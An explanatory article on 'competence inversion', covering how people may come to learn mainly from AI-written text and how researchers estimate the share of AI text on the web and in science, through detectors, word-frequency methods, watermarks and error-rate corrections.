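# Competence inversion: when people learn from AI-written text instead of primary sources

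## What would it mean for people and AI to swap roles as producers and learners of knowledge?

Competence inversion is a possible reversal of roles between people and artificial intelligence, in which AI becomes the main producer of text and knowledge and people become mainly its learners. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the first ones learned from books, papers and web pages that people had written. After an inversion, models would write most of the available text and make many of the new discoveries. People would learn from that output instead of from primary sources, meaning the documents, data and first-hand accounts in which claims originate.

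The phrase "competence inversion" has no settled definition and no known author. *Authority–Competence Inversion in Educational Institutions* (2026) has the closest wording, but it is about schools that respond to their own failings by tightening control over the people in them.

### From human text to AI text and back

A language model starts as a huge set of numbers, called parameters, that encode nothing useful. Its developers collect text, including the books, articles, websites and song lyrics mentioned in Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals*. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's only task is to assign a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. The training program compares those probabilities with the token the human writer used, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

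The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p was 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. Training lowers the total penalty over an enormous amount of text. Learning grammar helps with that, and so does learning facts, since a model that has learned where insulin comes from will predict the next word of a medical textbook better than one that hasn't.

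Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that this procedure aims at the most probable sequence of words, not factual certainty. This fairly describes the first stage of training. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and problems with checkable solutions, the last of which rewards correct answers. These later stages give the model something to learn from besides what people have already written.

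Some of a model's output stays in private chats, but some ends up in emails, posts, papers and web pages, where other people read it, often without knowing that a model wrote it. *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026) predicts that people will encounter much more of this text and adopt its patterns. The essay also points out that models have had very little access to unscripted conversation, which makes up most of human speech, so whatever people pick up from them comes from a lopsided sample of how people talk.

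Developers then collect text for the next model, including pages that earlier models wrote or helped write. TechRadar's *The disguise becomes part of the answer key* describes how models trained on newer scientific papers may learn AI-influenced prose as the norm. Researchers have named two ways this loop could go wrong. In model collapse, models lose accuracy and variety by learning from other models' output. In knowledge collapse, what a society knows narrows or decays because people rely on AI answers.

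*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes language models as both reservoirs and conduits of cultural information, with feedback between them and the people who use them. People and models can learn from each other in this way while people remain the main source of knowledge. Competence inversion is the further claim that AI has become the main source.

### Four claims that can come apart

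"The balance has tipped" could mean at least four things:

- Production: language models write most of the text in some body of writing, such as new web pages or journal abstracts.
- Discovery: AI systems find much of what is new, whether that is a proof, a drug or a way of playing a game.
- Consultation: people who want to know something read an AI answer and leave the source behind it unopened.
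- Learning: people change in response to models more than models change in response to people, and they retain what they took over.

A medical question shows how loosely these roles are connected. A sixty-year-old woman with high blood pressure wants to know whether a new drug her doctor suggested will lower her risk of a stroke. The answer originally comes from the report of a clinical trial.

Suppose the researchers designed and ran the trial themselves and let a language model draft the report, which she then reads. Production has passed to AI and nothing else has. Now suppose an AI system picked out the molecule, and people tested it and wrote up the results by hand. That is discovery without production. Or the whole thing is human work from start to finish, but she asks a chatbot and never opens the report, which is consultation alone. (The chatbot's reply is also text, and this exposes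 a choice in the production claim. A count of published pages leaves private replies out, and a count that took them in would give AI a larger share.)

Learning is the hardest of the four to identify. She might read the chatbot's answer, take the pills, and a week later be unable to explain what they do, in which case she has consulted AI but learned almost nothing from it. Or she might never use a chatbot and get her explanation from a nurse who got it from one.

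Experiments also give some reason to distinguish discovering knowledge from learning it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) compares people and machines on a problem-solving task. In a five-minute practice phase, the people got through six practice networks and the machines got through 1,000. People could easily learn and pass on some strategies that they rarely found themselves, and these could continue to shape how people solved the problem. But the paper also allows that there may be machine strategies that people can't preserve or even learn. In those cases, AI would make the discoveries and people would use the results without learning the strategies behind them.

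Discovery doesn't require writing either. The standard example, which *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) retells, is Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make the move. The move came from games the program had played against itself, not from imitating people.

People and AI may each change in response to the other. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation in which people can learn from an AI system while the system keeps adjusting itself to the population's average. Each side then learns from the other, so the claim about who learns from whom becomes a question of how much each side learns.

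Competence inversion in the full sense requires all four claims, but they are not equally important. People argue most readily about the claim on production because output seems easy to count, though in practice it is hard to count because AI text carries no reliable label. Yet this claim is the least informative about competence, since a machine can write more than people do without having learned anything they don't know.

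### What a primary source gives that a summary does not

Suppose the trial report contains the following. Over three years, 5 in 100 patients on a placebo had a stroke, compared with 4 in 100 on the drug. That is a 20% relative reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 34%. The trial excluded people with kidney disease, and the drug's manufacturer paid for the trial. An appendix contains the analysis plan and full tables.

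A patient might read in a summary that "the drug cuts the risk of stroke by a fifth." The sentence is accurate but leaves out nearly everything she could use to judge it. It omits who ran the trial and who paid for it, that the result may not apply if her kidneys are bad, and that the benefit comes to one stroke avoided per hundred patients. It also replaces the stated uncertainty, which ranges from a trivial effect to a large one, with a single figure, and gives her nothing to check the claim against.

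*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence. It argues that readers become passive when answers arrive finished, "without visible traces of uncertainty, conflict, or evidential grounding". The paper attributes this to the architecture of generative systems, which it says have no internal means of testing or withdrawing a claim. That explanation fits a bare language model better than a chatbot that searches the web, runs code and links to what it found. The point about readers applies to both, because even a correct answer gives them nothing to evaluate when it arrives in finished form.

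Primary sources are not always the best thing to read. A single trial's result can be due to chance, so a review that pools twenty trials is usually a better guide, even though it is a summary. Many patients would also misread a confidence interval. People are poor at judging even the sources they can see. *Generativism* (Li and Zheng, 2026) cites a national sample in which most American high school students could not reliably tell credible online content from untrustworthy content, and a second study in which highly educated adults did badly at judging unfamiliar websites unless they used the methods of professional fact-checkers. Chatbot use should therefore be compared with what the same people did before, which was seldom to read the trial report carefully.

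### What is new, given encyclopedias and search engines

Before people learned from AI-written text, they asked a doctor, opened an encyclopedia or a textbook, or typed a few words into a search engine. Ghafouri treats deference to credentialed experts as a rational strategy that let a community know more than any one member could. The errors that come with such deference also predate AI. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) reviews studies in which people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge. In another study, people who were only told that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher. So reading summaries, and overestimating one's own understanding as a result, can't be what is new about learning from AI.

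One possible change is that readers no longer see the sources. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, contrasts chatbots with search engines, which by default showed a ranked list, competing viewpoints and where the information came from. A chatbot combines searching, filtering and explaining into one fluent answer. The difference is partly one of degree, since an encyclopedia also gives one answer and many chatbots now show links. But thousands of people read the same encyclopedia article, so when someone finds a mistake, an editor can correct it for all of them. A chatbot writes a new answer to each question, and that answer may have only one reader.

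Another candidate is the price. Ghafouri writes the decision to rely on AI as a comparison of expected utilities. A person accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI) × B − C(AI) > P(own) × B − C(own),

where B is the benefit of getting the task right, each P is the person's own estimate of the chance of success by that route, and each C is the mental effort it costs. Take B = 10 and some invented figures. Reading the trial report gives a 0.9 chance of success at a cost of 4, so it is worth 5. Asking the chatbot gives a 0.7 chance at a cost of 0.5 and is worth 6.5. The person asks the chatbot while believing it to be the less reliable of the two. Ghafouri derives a testable prediction from this, that people will defer more as the task gets harder, even if the AI gets no better. On this view nothing about human nature has changed since the encyclopedia, and the effort of getting a synthesized answer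 to one's exact question has dropped close to zero.

Authorship may be the most important difference between AI and earlier technologies such as the printing press, which copied what somebody had written. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that earlier technologies changed how culture spread but still needed people to replicate it, whereas AI might start to replace key parts of what people did. Levin Brinkmann of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development made a similar point to Communications of the ACM, saying the new development is that "the artifact is produced by the technology itself".

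*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* reports a 2025 argument by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that large models are a social technology, like markets, bureaucracies and the printing press. Such technologies summarize and reorganize what people have made, and lose some of it in the process. This is a serious objection to the idea that people and AI are swapping roles, because if that is all models do, someone who learns from a chatbot is learning indirectly from other people, as they would from a very good encyclopedia. The objection depends on whether AI can make discoveries. AlphaGo's Move 37 was not in any human record it could have summarized, so the description already fails for some AI systems. It also fails for language models to the extent that they too produce results nobody had.

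### Neighbouring ideas

The closest thing to a name for the production claim is "the Inversion", a term used by David M. Berry, a scholar of digital culture. In *The Inversion and the Algorithmic Condition* (2024), it refers to the moment when AI output overwhelms human cultural production, so that people may come to assume a machine made any given work until someone proves otherwise. The term comes from YouTube, where in 2013 bots pretending to be people made up as much of the traffic as real visitors did. Some employees feared that the fraud detection system would start treating the bots as real and the humans as fake. Berry applies the term to cultural production, although the YouTube bots were a fake audience and wrote nothing.

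Berry (2026), in *Inversions and Vectors*, concedes that the term "inversion" had combined three ideas. The first is a threshold, where the share of synthetic content is large enough to change what people can assume about all content. The second is a reversal of creator and creation, in which the designer becomes a curator of machine output and the writer a prompt engineer. The third is concealment, in which familiar forms persist and hide their changed origin. Berry thinks the threshold has arguably been crossed for images and discourse but offers no count. A count could in principle settle whether it has, but the other two ideas are interpretations in Marxist terms, and it is hard to see what measurement would refute them.

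Li and Zheng use a similar phrase, "production-comprehension inversion", for a reversal in the order of steps within one person's learning, which is a much smaller change than a shift in who writes most of the world's text. Teachers have generally assumed that a student first understands a subject and then writes a good essay about it, so the essay can serve as evidence of understanding. A student with a chatbot often starts from the finished draft and learns, if at all, by questioning it. Li and Zheng are fairly hopeful about this reversal and propose exercises in which students criticize and repair AI drafts. Their theory is a conceptual framework that nobody has yet tested as a whole.

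Messeri and Crockett, an anthropologist and a psychologist, sorted published proposals for AI in research into four visions that together span the research process: an Oracle that digests the literature, a Surrogate that stands in for data or human participants, a Quant that analyses data too large or complex for people, and an Arbiter that judges papers. They warn that these uses could foster three illusions among scientists and lead to a science in which "we produce more but understand less". Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon because they have a model that predicts it. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. They may also believe a tool is neutral when it reflects the standpoint of its makers and its training data.

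Their article is a perspective piece that extrapolates from experiments on individual overconfidence to whole fields, so its larger claim is still a forecast. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) has since studied the narrowing of methods in a simulation. A test of the claim about learning has to measure what people can explain or do without access to AI. If people are overconfident about their own understanding, their reports of what they have learned from AI are unreliable. If Li and Zheng are right about the essay, the work people produce with AI is not a reliable measure either.

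## How can AI-written text be measured?

To check the claim about production, researchers have to estimate what share of a body of text was written by language models. Because there are no reliable labels, they infer the share from the wording. Some run a detector on each text, while others count how often certain words appear across thousands of texts without classifying any single one. Both methods use the same equation, and the estimate is only as accurate as the error rates entered into it.

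### How a detector learns

An older kind of detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model. It averages −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gives each token. Language models are trained to minimize this same quantity, and perplexity is the exponential of the average. Text from a language model tends to be predictable, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. But famous human texts are predictable too, because they appear many times in training data. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives this as the reason perplexity-based detectors fail on the Declaration of Independence. *Pangram is good* (Wheeler, 2026) reports that GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies partly on perplexity, labels the US Constitution as AI-generated.

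Emi and Spero founded the company that sells Pangram, a detector that doesn't use perplexity. It is a neural network that learns from labelled examples, in roughly these steps:

1. The company collects human writing, about 28 million documents in the 2024 version. All of it dates from 2021 or earlier, so that AI text is unlikely to slip in under the wrong label.
2. Language models write a "mirror" of a human document. One prompt might ask for a title for an essay, and the next for an essay with that title. The two texts share a subject, so the network can't separate them by topic and has to learn differences in the writing.
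3. The network trains on a first batch of pairs. Emi and Spero found that adding more random examples soon stopped helping, because the network already got nearly all of them right.
4. The partly trained network then scores a large pool of human text. The documents it wrongly calls AI go into the training set along with new mirrors of them, and the network trains again.

The last step, called hard negative mining, lowers the false positive rate the most because it repeatedly trains the network on the human writing it is most likely to misclassify as AI-written.

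A yes-or-no verdict suits text that is all human or all AI, and a lot of writing is neither. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, cite an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests asked the model to change text that the user had supplied. Their detector, EditLens, estimates how much AI changed a text, and anyone can download its weights. For training, they had three language models edit human texts from before 2022, with instructions from a list of 303 that ranged from correcting mistakes to rewriting everything. They then measured how far each edited version had moved from the original. One of their measures turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and computes

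distance = 1 − cosine similarity,

which is 0 for identical texts. EditLens sees only the edited version and learns to predict the distance, so a user doesn't need the original.

The score changed as a measure of AI involvement should. It rose with each of five successive AI edits, barely moved when AI edited AI-generated text, and fell by an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 when human experts edited AI text. These tests matter because human editing also changes a text, so distance from an original may not reflect AI involvement. EditLens correctly classified 90% of texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated, compared with 73% for the version of Pangram available at the time.

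### How often detectors are wrong

Those figures come from the tools' developers. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports an independent test on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news stories, résumés, reviews and parts of novels, and on versions of the same passages written by four AI models. At a cut-off score of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. An older open detector, trained on GPT-2 output, flagged 95% of the human passages. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them.

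The research group Epoch AI set a harder task for the versions available in June 2026. It took 495 passages by 99 well-known authors, all from before 2022, and had three recent models read five passages by an author and then write new pieces imitating that author. The models also wrote on the same subjects from a plain prompt of a few words.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Imitations of scientists missed |
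|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 | 29 of 99 |

Plain AI text rarely evaded detection, but a quarter or more of the imitated scientific writing did. AI-written mathematics is even harder to detect. In *SnapJudge* (2026), EditLens caught about a quarter of AI-written mathematical prose at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and it did badly on proofs.

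A zero in such a table still allows a false positive rate of up to about 3/n at 95% confidence, where n is the number of independent human texts tested. For 495 passages that is 0.6%. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Reagle got no flags on 278 student responses from before ChatGPT, which rules out only rates above about 1.1%. In the larger sample of *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, or 0.01%. The company's own *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector falsely flags 0.0041% of human texts and misses 0.34% of AI texts.

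All these tests use old writing as their sample of human text. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, veryfineprint objects that a detector may have memorized old published work. In the worst case, it would recognize anything from before ChatGPT and still do badly on new human writing. The best evidence against this is in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which found very low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release. Few such essays are published online, so memorization is unlikely to explain those low rates.

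Low error rates still need a correction before a count of flags becomes an estimate of a share. Let s be the true share of AI texts in a collection. The detector catches a proportion TPR of them (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a proportion FPR of the human ones (the false positive rate), so

flagged = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR.

Solving for s gives

s = (flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a detector has a true positive rate (TPR) of 95% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, and it flags 10% of a collection, then the estimated share of AI-written texts is s = (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01), or about 9.6%. This is close to the 10% flagged because the human texts the detector wrongly flags and the AI texts it misses partly cancel out.

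Now suppose that the detector flags 2.5% of texts and its FPR is 1.7%. Then s = 0.8/93.3, which is under 0.9%, and about two-thirds of the flagged texts are human. The estimate is also sensitive to the FPR. With the same 2.5% flagged, the estimated share would be 1.6% if the FPR were 1%, and zero if it were 2.5%. So measuring a small share requires knowing the false positive rate on the same kind of text to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

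*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports results for two detectors on 20,100 control pages that contained almost no AI text. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of them, while an open detector flagged 1,593. Anyone who used the open detector without a correction would have reported that AI wrote nearly 8% of those pages. With Pangram, the larger worry is missing AI text. If it catches only 75% of AI text, as it did with the imitated scientific writing, a flagged share of 10% would mean a true share of about 13%, but nobody knows how many authors ask for imitations.

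### Counting words instead of texts

In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues used the same reasoning without a detector. They treated a body of text as a mixture,

(1 − a)H + aA,

where H is the distribution of words in human text, A is the distribution in AI text, and a is the unknown AI share. Researchers can get H from text that predates ChatGPT, and A by having a model write texts of the same kind.

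For example, suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences, and a new batch of papers has it in 1.4% of sentences. If a is the share of sentences written by AI, then 1.4 = (1 − a) × 1 + a × 5, so a is 10%. This is the same calculation as the detector correction, with H (1%) as the false positive rate and A (5%) as the true positive rate. "Pivotal" would be a very poor detector of single AI sentences, because it appears in only one in twenty of them. Over a million sentences, though, the chance errors average out, so the AI share can be estimated.

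Different words will give slightly different answers, so the method fits them all together. For each candidate value of a, it computes how probable the observed texts would be under that mixture, and keeps the value that makes

Σ log[(1 − a)H(x) + aA(x)]

as large as possible, where the sum runs over the texts x.

Liang's group first applied the method to peer reviews for AI conferences. As Gray (2025) recounts in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, some common adjectives were ten to thirty times as frequent in 2023 reviews as in earlier years, while reviews for the Nature journals showed no such pattern. The group then studied papers and found that the share of AI-written text had grown in every field. A revised version put that share as high as 22% in some subject areas by September 2024.

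Mixture estimation depends on having the right A, and nobody knows which models authors used or what they asked for. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues avoided the need for A by comparing the share of abstracts that contained a given word, p, with the share expected from the trend of earlier years, q. If the trend is right, the extra abstracts must have been written or edited with a language model, so the share of affected abstracts is at least p − q. The true share may be higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding that word. Gray gives their result as about 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers.

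Gray's own calculation uses full papers. The final search used eight words, including "additionally", "crucial", "valuable" and "pivotal", and counted papers that had at least two of them. To get q, Gray took the fastest growth in any one year up to 2022, which was 11.5%, and assumed that the count would keep growing at that rate. This gave a prediction of 848,699 papers for 2024. The actual number was 1,580,170, so p was about 26.4% of all papers, q was 14.2%, and the gap was 12.2 percentage points. If anything, using the fastest year's growth lowers the estimate. As a check, Gray ran the same search with "red", "blue" and "yellow", and the surplus was close to zero.

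The same eight words gave a surplus of only 1.4% when Gray searched titles and abstracts alone. The surplus was smaller because a short text has less room for two marker words, which puts the lower bound far below the true share. Figures from abstracts and full papers therefore aren't comparable, even when they come from the same method.

### What throws the estimates off

Anything that changes a detector's error rate after it has been measured will bias the estimate. Short texts can do this because they contain less evidence. Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of 0.75% for Pangram and 1% for GPTZero on restaurant reviews of all lengths, but 2.5% and 3.3% on reviews of under 50 words. *Is Pangram useful?*, an anonymous web page, claims that Pangram flags some passages of under 60 words by Thomas Aquinas, who died in 1274. This is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern.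 Many social media posts are this short, and false positive rates of 2 or 3% would make a low share of AI-written posts almost impossible to measure.

Detection errors are more serious when they fall on a particular group, such as second-language writers. An earlier study led by Liang ran detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for foreign learners, and found them consistently biased against these writers. In response, Emi and Spero tested Pangram, which flagged as AI-written none of those essays, none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities. They reported that GPTZero still flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays after an update meant to fix the problem.

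Pangram (2026) lists fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements in version 3.3, so the detector evidently still made some of these errors before then. The company also acknowledged a slight rise in false positives on human text that had gone through Google Translate. The excess vocabulary method is less prone to this bias because it compares a literature with its own past. Its baseline includes any second-language style that was already present in 2020.

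New models and deliberate disguise lower the true positive rate. When Thai and colleagues tested EditLens on text from a model it had not trained on, its score on the three-way sorting task (F1, which combines misses and false alarms) fell from 0.90 to 0.85. Emi and Spero predicted in 2024 that only Pangram would keep its accuracy as models improved. It has done well, but only with regular retraining, and the stated improvements in version 3.3 also included better detection of the latest models. "Humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to pass as human, affected detectors unevenly. After Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through a humanizer called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

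Authors can read the list of marker words and avoid them, which makes word counts easier to evade than most detectors. Gray reports that several well-known marker words suddenly stopped rising in March and April 2024, just as the first studies appeared and people began to discuss them. Authors had presumably started deleting the words or telling the model to avoid them, which hides AI text and makes A look smaller than the original estimate. Gray therefore used less famous markers, which kept rising. Gray also suggests counting words that models use less than people do, since an author would have to add them back to escape notice.

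The opposite error arises if people pick up the models' vocabulary in their own writing. In the invented example, suppose that human use of "pivotal" has risen from 1% of sentences to 1.2%. The observed 1.4% then implies an AI share of about 5%, but the old baseline would give 10%. A frequency count alone can't show whether someone learned a word from a chatbot or pasted in the chatbot's paragraph, and it becomes less reliable for this purpose each year after the baseline.

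### Disputed flags

Most public arguments about AI detectors concern individual texts. According to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), the newsletter platform Substack began letting readers scan posts with the detector Pangram in 2026, so a post wrongly flagged as AI-written can now embarrass its writer in public.

In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer investigates one such flag. According to deBoer, a reader noticed that Pangram rated a 300-word section of one of deBoer's essays as 100% AI. Pangram rated the whole essay, about 5,000 words long, as 100% human, and did the same for smaller pieces of the flagged section. DeBoer denies using AI, but nobody else can check that because the essay dates from well after ChatGPT's release. A second experiment avoids this problem by starting with text that predates ChatGPT. DeBoer added 71 words by ChatGPT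 to a 239-word paragraph from 2017, and Pangram rated the whole passage as 100% AI, though ChatGPT wrote only 23% of the words.

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram 4.1 rated a published article as 93% human, although the article openly included many passages written by ChatGPT. In another trial, the same sentences received different labels when the text around them changed.

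Pangram's makers mainly reply that false positives are rare. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) puts the rate at about one human document in 10,000, varying with the kind of text. The company claims one in 24,000 for Pangram 4, though The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* points out that this figure comes from the company's own benchmarks. Spero told CJR that people distrust Pangram because a dozen earlier detectors were bad. Pangram's defenders also say that errors someone deliberately produces don't count. DeBoer answers that some people naturally write in the style that triggers these errors, and that a prolific writer will get a few false flags even at the company's rates. At 0.19%, 1,200 posts would produce two or three.

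Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different texts. The independent tests used passages that were wholly human or wholly AI, and the low error rates hold up on those. DeBoer's ChatGPT experiment and the French article involve mixed documents, which these tests did not cover. A likely source of the contradictions is that Pangram splits longer documents into segments before scoring them, so the same sentence can be scored alongside different text each time. (In May 2026, the company changed how it splits documents of over 450 words.) Requarth used to think detectors were good only for measuring whole populations of text. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, he takes a more favorable view but still advises some skepticism about the companies' error rates.

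Occasional wrong flags do little harm to an estimate of the share of text that is AI-written, as long as their rate is known. Documents that mix human and AI writing are a bigger problem, because it isn't clear how they should be classified.

### What to count

AI-generated text is text whose wording a model mostly produced, and AI-assisted text is text that a person wrote and a model then edited, translated or extended. Only AI-generated text clearly supports the claim that AI has taken over production, but the two can be hard to separate. Thai and colleagues distinguish documents in which a person and a model wrote separate paragraphs, so that each word has one author, from documents in which a model paraphrased a person's paragraph. In a paraphrase, the model may have chosen all the words and the person all the content, so there is no good way to attribute a given sentence to just one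 of them.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared about 45,000 human and AI-generated texts with 273,420 AI-edited ones. Generated text had much higher lexical diversity (a more varied vocabulary) than human text, and higher entropy (a more even spread over that vocabulary). Editing raised diversity only a little and lowered entropy. Edited text is therefore not simply a weaker version of generated text, and one scale can't cover both. A method based on signs of AI found in fully generated text may count edited text as human or as AI, without anyone having decided which it should be.

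*MixDetect* (2026) measures the amount of AI editing by multiplying the share of a text that the model changed by how heavily it changed that share. An essay gets a score of 0.2 whether a model rewrites a quarter of it at an intensity of 0.8 or lightly polishes all of it at 0.2, though most teachers would treat the two cases very differently.

Commercial detectors turn these scales into labels, and the choice of label changes the count. Pangram 3.0 had four labels, and The Decoder reported that the company called the boundaries between them "more of an art than a science". Pangram reported that it wrongly labelled 0.0064% of human essays as fully AI-generated and 25 times as many, 0.16%, as having at least some AI assistance. It also said that the free version would show lightly assisted text as human and moderately assisted text as AI-generated, so a free user and a subscriber could get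 different counts from the same collection.

Longer texts are also more likely to contain at least one false flag. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) splits each book into windows and groups books by the share of windows flagged as AI-written: none, up to 25%, or more than 25%. At the false-flag rate the study cites for the detector, 0.04% per window, a human-written book of 250 windows has a 1 − 0.9996^250, or nearly 10%, chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. The middle group could therefore contain many books with no AI text, while the group above 25% would contain hardly any.

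The measured share of AI text also depends on whether a study counts documents, words or views. A hypothetical website has 100 articles. AI generated 40 of them, each with 250 words and 20 views. People wrote the other 60, which average 1,500 words and 320 views. AI therefore produced 40% of the documents and 10% of the words, and its articles received 4% of the views. A headline could correctly report any of these figures. Counting documents or words is enough to study who writes, but studying what people learn from depends much more on views, which most studies of AI text don't have.

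### Evidence from outside the text

A chemist might have a new idea about a catalyst and ask a model to write it up, or the model might suggest the idea and write the paper for the chemist to sign. The two papers could be identical word for word, so any method based only on the words would give them the same score. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* raises a similar objection when it asks what anyone would learn about the reasoning if a detector attributed every sentence perfectly.

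A text may still contain clues about who supplied its ideas. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) had language models judge separately who wrote the prose and who supplied the ideas, across all four combinations of human and AI. Models with greater general capability got both right more often, with a correlation of 0.94. This suggests that human and AI ideas differ statistically to some degree, at least when a text's ideas have a clear source. In ordinary work, people and models pass ideas back and forth, and the clues will weaken if people come to think more like the models they consult. A text contains no clues about its readership, because people read it after it is finished, so readership has to be measured with page views, surveys or experiments.

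Watermarks give better evidence of where the wording came from. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when a model could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally determines the choice. With a watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

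In a simplified version with two equally good words at each point, human writing would agree with the watermark's key about half the time. The chance that it would agree at 20 points in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. If a model proofread an essay and chose only three words, human writing would match the key at those three points one time in eight, which is too often for a match to prove anything. This is why Anthropic warns that the watermark works poorly on short, factual or lightly edited text. But its false positive rate can be calculated rather than estimated from old essays, and should not depend on a writer's style or first language.

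The coverage is patchy, however. About 190 organizations signed the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content in July 2026, but each developer has its own key, and text from before the change has no mark. On some older Claude models, the watermark may be unreliable when a user changes the settings that control randomness, according to Anthropic's help page. A complete rewrite removes the watermark, but a translation by Claude carries it in full because the model chose every word. A Korean scientist's own paper, translated into English by Claude, would therefore look the same as one that Claude made up. Anthropic says the mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

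Disclosure could make that distinction if authors were candid, but so far few have been. Gray cites surveys from September 2023 in which perhaps 25–30% of researchers had used language models to help write manuscripts, whereas fewer than 500 papers in two large databases acknowledged any such use that year. Part of the gap is legitimate, because many publishers don't require authors to declare copyediting, and authors decide for themselves what counts as copyediting. Declared papers are more useful for testing detectors and word lists on real papers with known AI use than for estimating how many papers used AI.

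Usage logs are the only source that records the order of events. A chatbot company can see whether a user pasted in a finished draft or typed a one-line request, and often who first proposed the idea. OpenAI used such records to find that two-thirds of writing requests concern the user's own text, which suggests that a good deal of what detectors call AI began as human writing. But this is a share of requests, not published words, and one request for a new text can produce far more words than a dozen requests to fix a paragraph. The company also can't see what users do with the replies. Measuring how much of that text is published would require matching private conversations with public documents, which raises privacy problems.

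## How much of social media and the web is written by AI?

The broadest count of AI text on the web is Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026). They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies the public web about once a month. The sample had 490,000 English-language pages, with 10,000 drawn at random from each of 49 copies made between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page from 0 to 1 with the open version of EditLens, a detector that estimates how much AI changed a text, and counted scores of at least 0.2 as significant signs of AI authorship.

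In July 2026, a detector with a low cut-off flagged 10% of web pages as AI text. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the figure was about 1%, presumably almost all false positives. Correcting for false positives changes the estimate little, because the detector also misses some AI pages. The low cut-off has a larger effect because it includes pages that a person wrote and a model substantially edited, so the share written entirely by AI is probably below 10%.

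An archive of the web also holds many pages older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, 35% showed signs of AI. This figure better reflects current writing, but it is less reliable. Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, so it is based on at most about 1,500 pages from the July sample, and sites that date their pages may not be typical. Pew Research Center notes that Dolezal and colleagues, using the Internet Archive, also found 35% among newly published websites. By either estimate, AI has not written most of the new public web.

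As a check, Pew ran 62,370 of the pages through the commercial detector Pangram 3.3, which agreed with the open model on 96% of them. Because people wrote most of the pages, two detectors flagging pages at random, at the same rates, would agree on about 90%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. The two detectors' totals were also close, partly because Pew chose the 0.2 cut-off to bring the open model into line with Pangram. The upward trend is much more certain than the exact level.

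AI text is also unevenly spread. Pew's six-month averages for the main types of web address show the following shares of flagged pages:

| Start of period | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| January 2023 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| January 2024 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| January 2025 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| January 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

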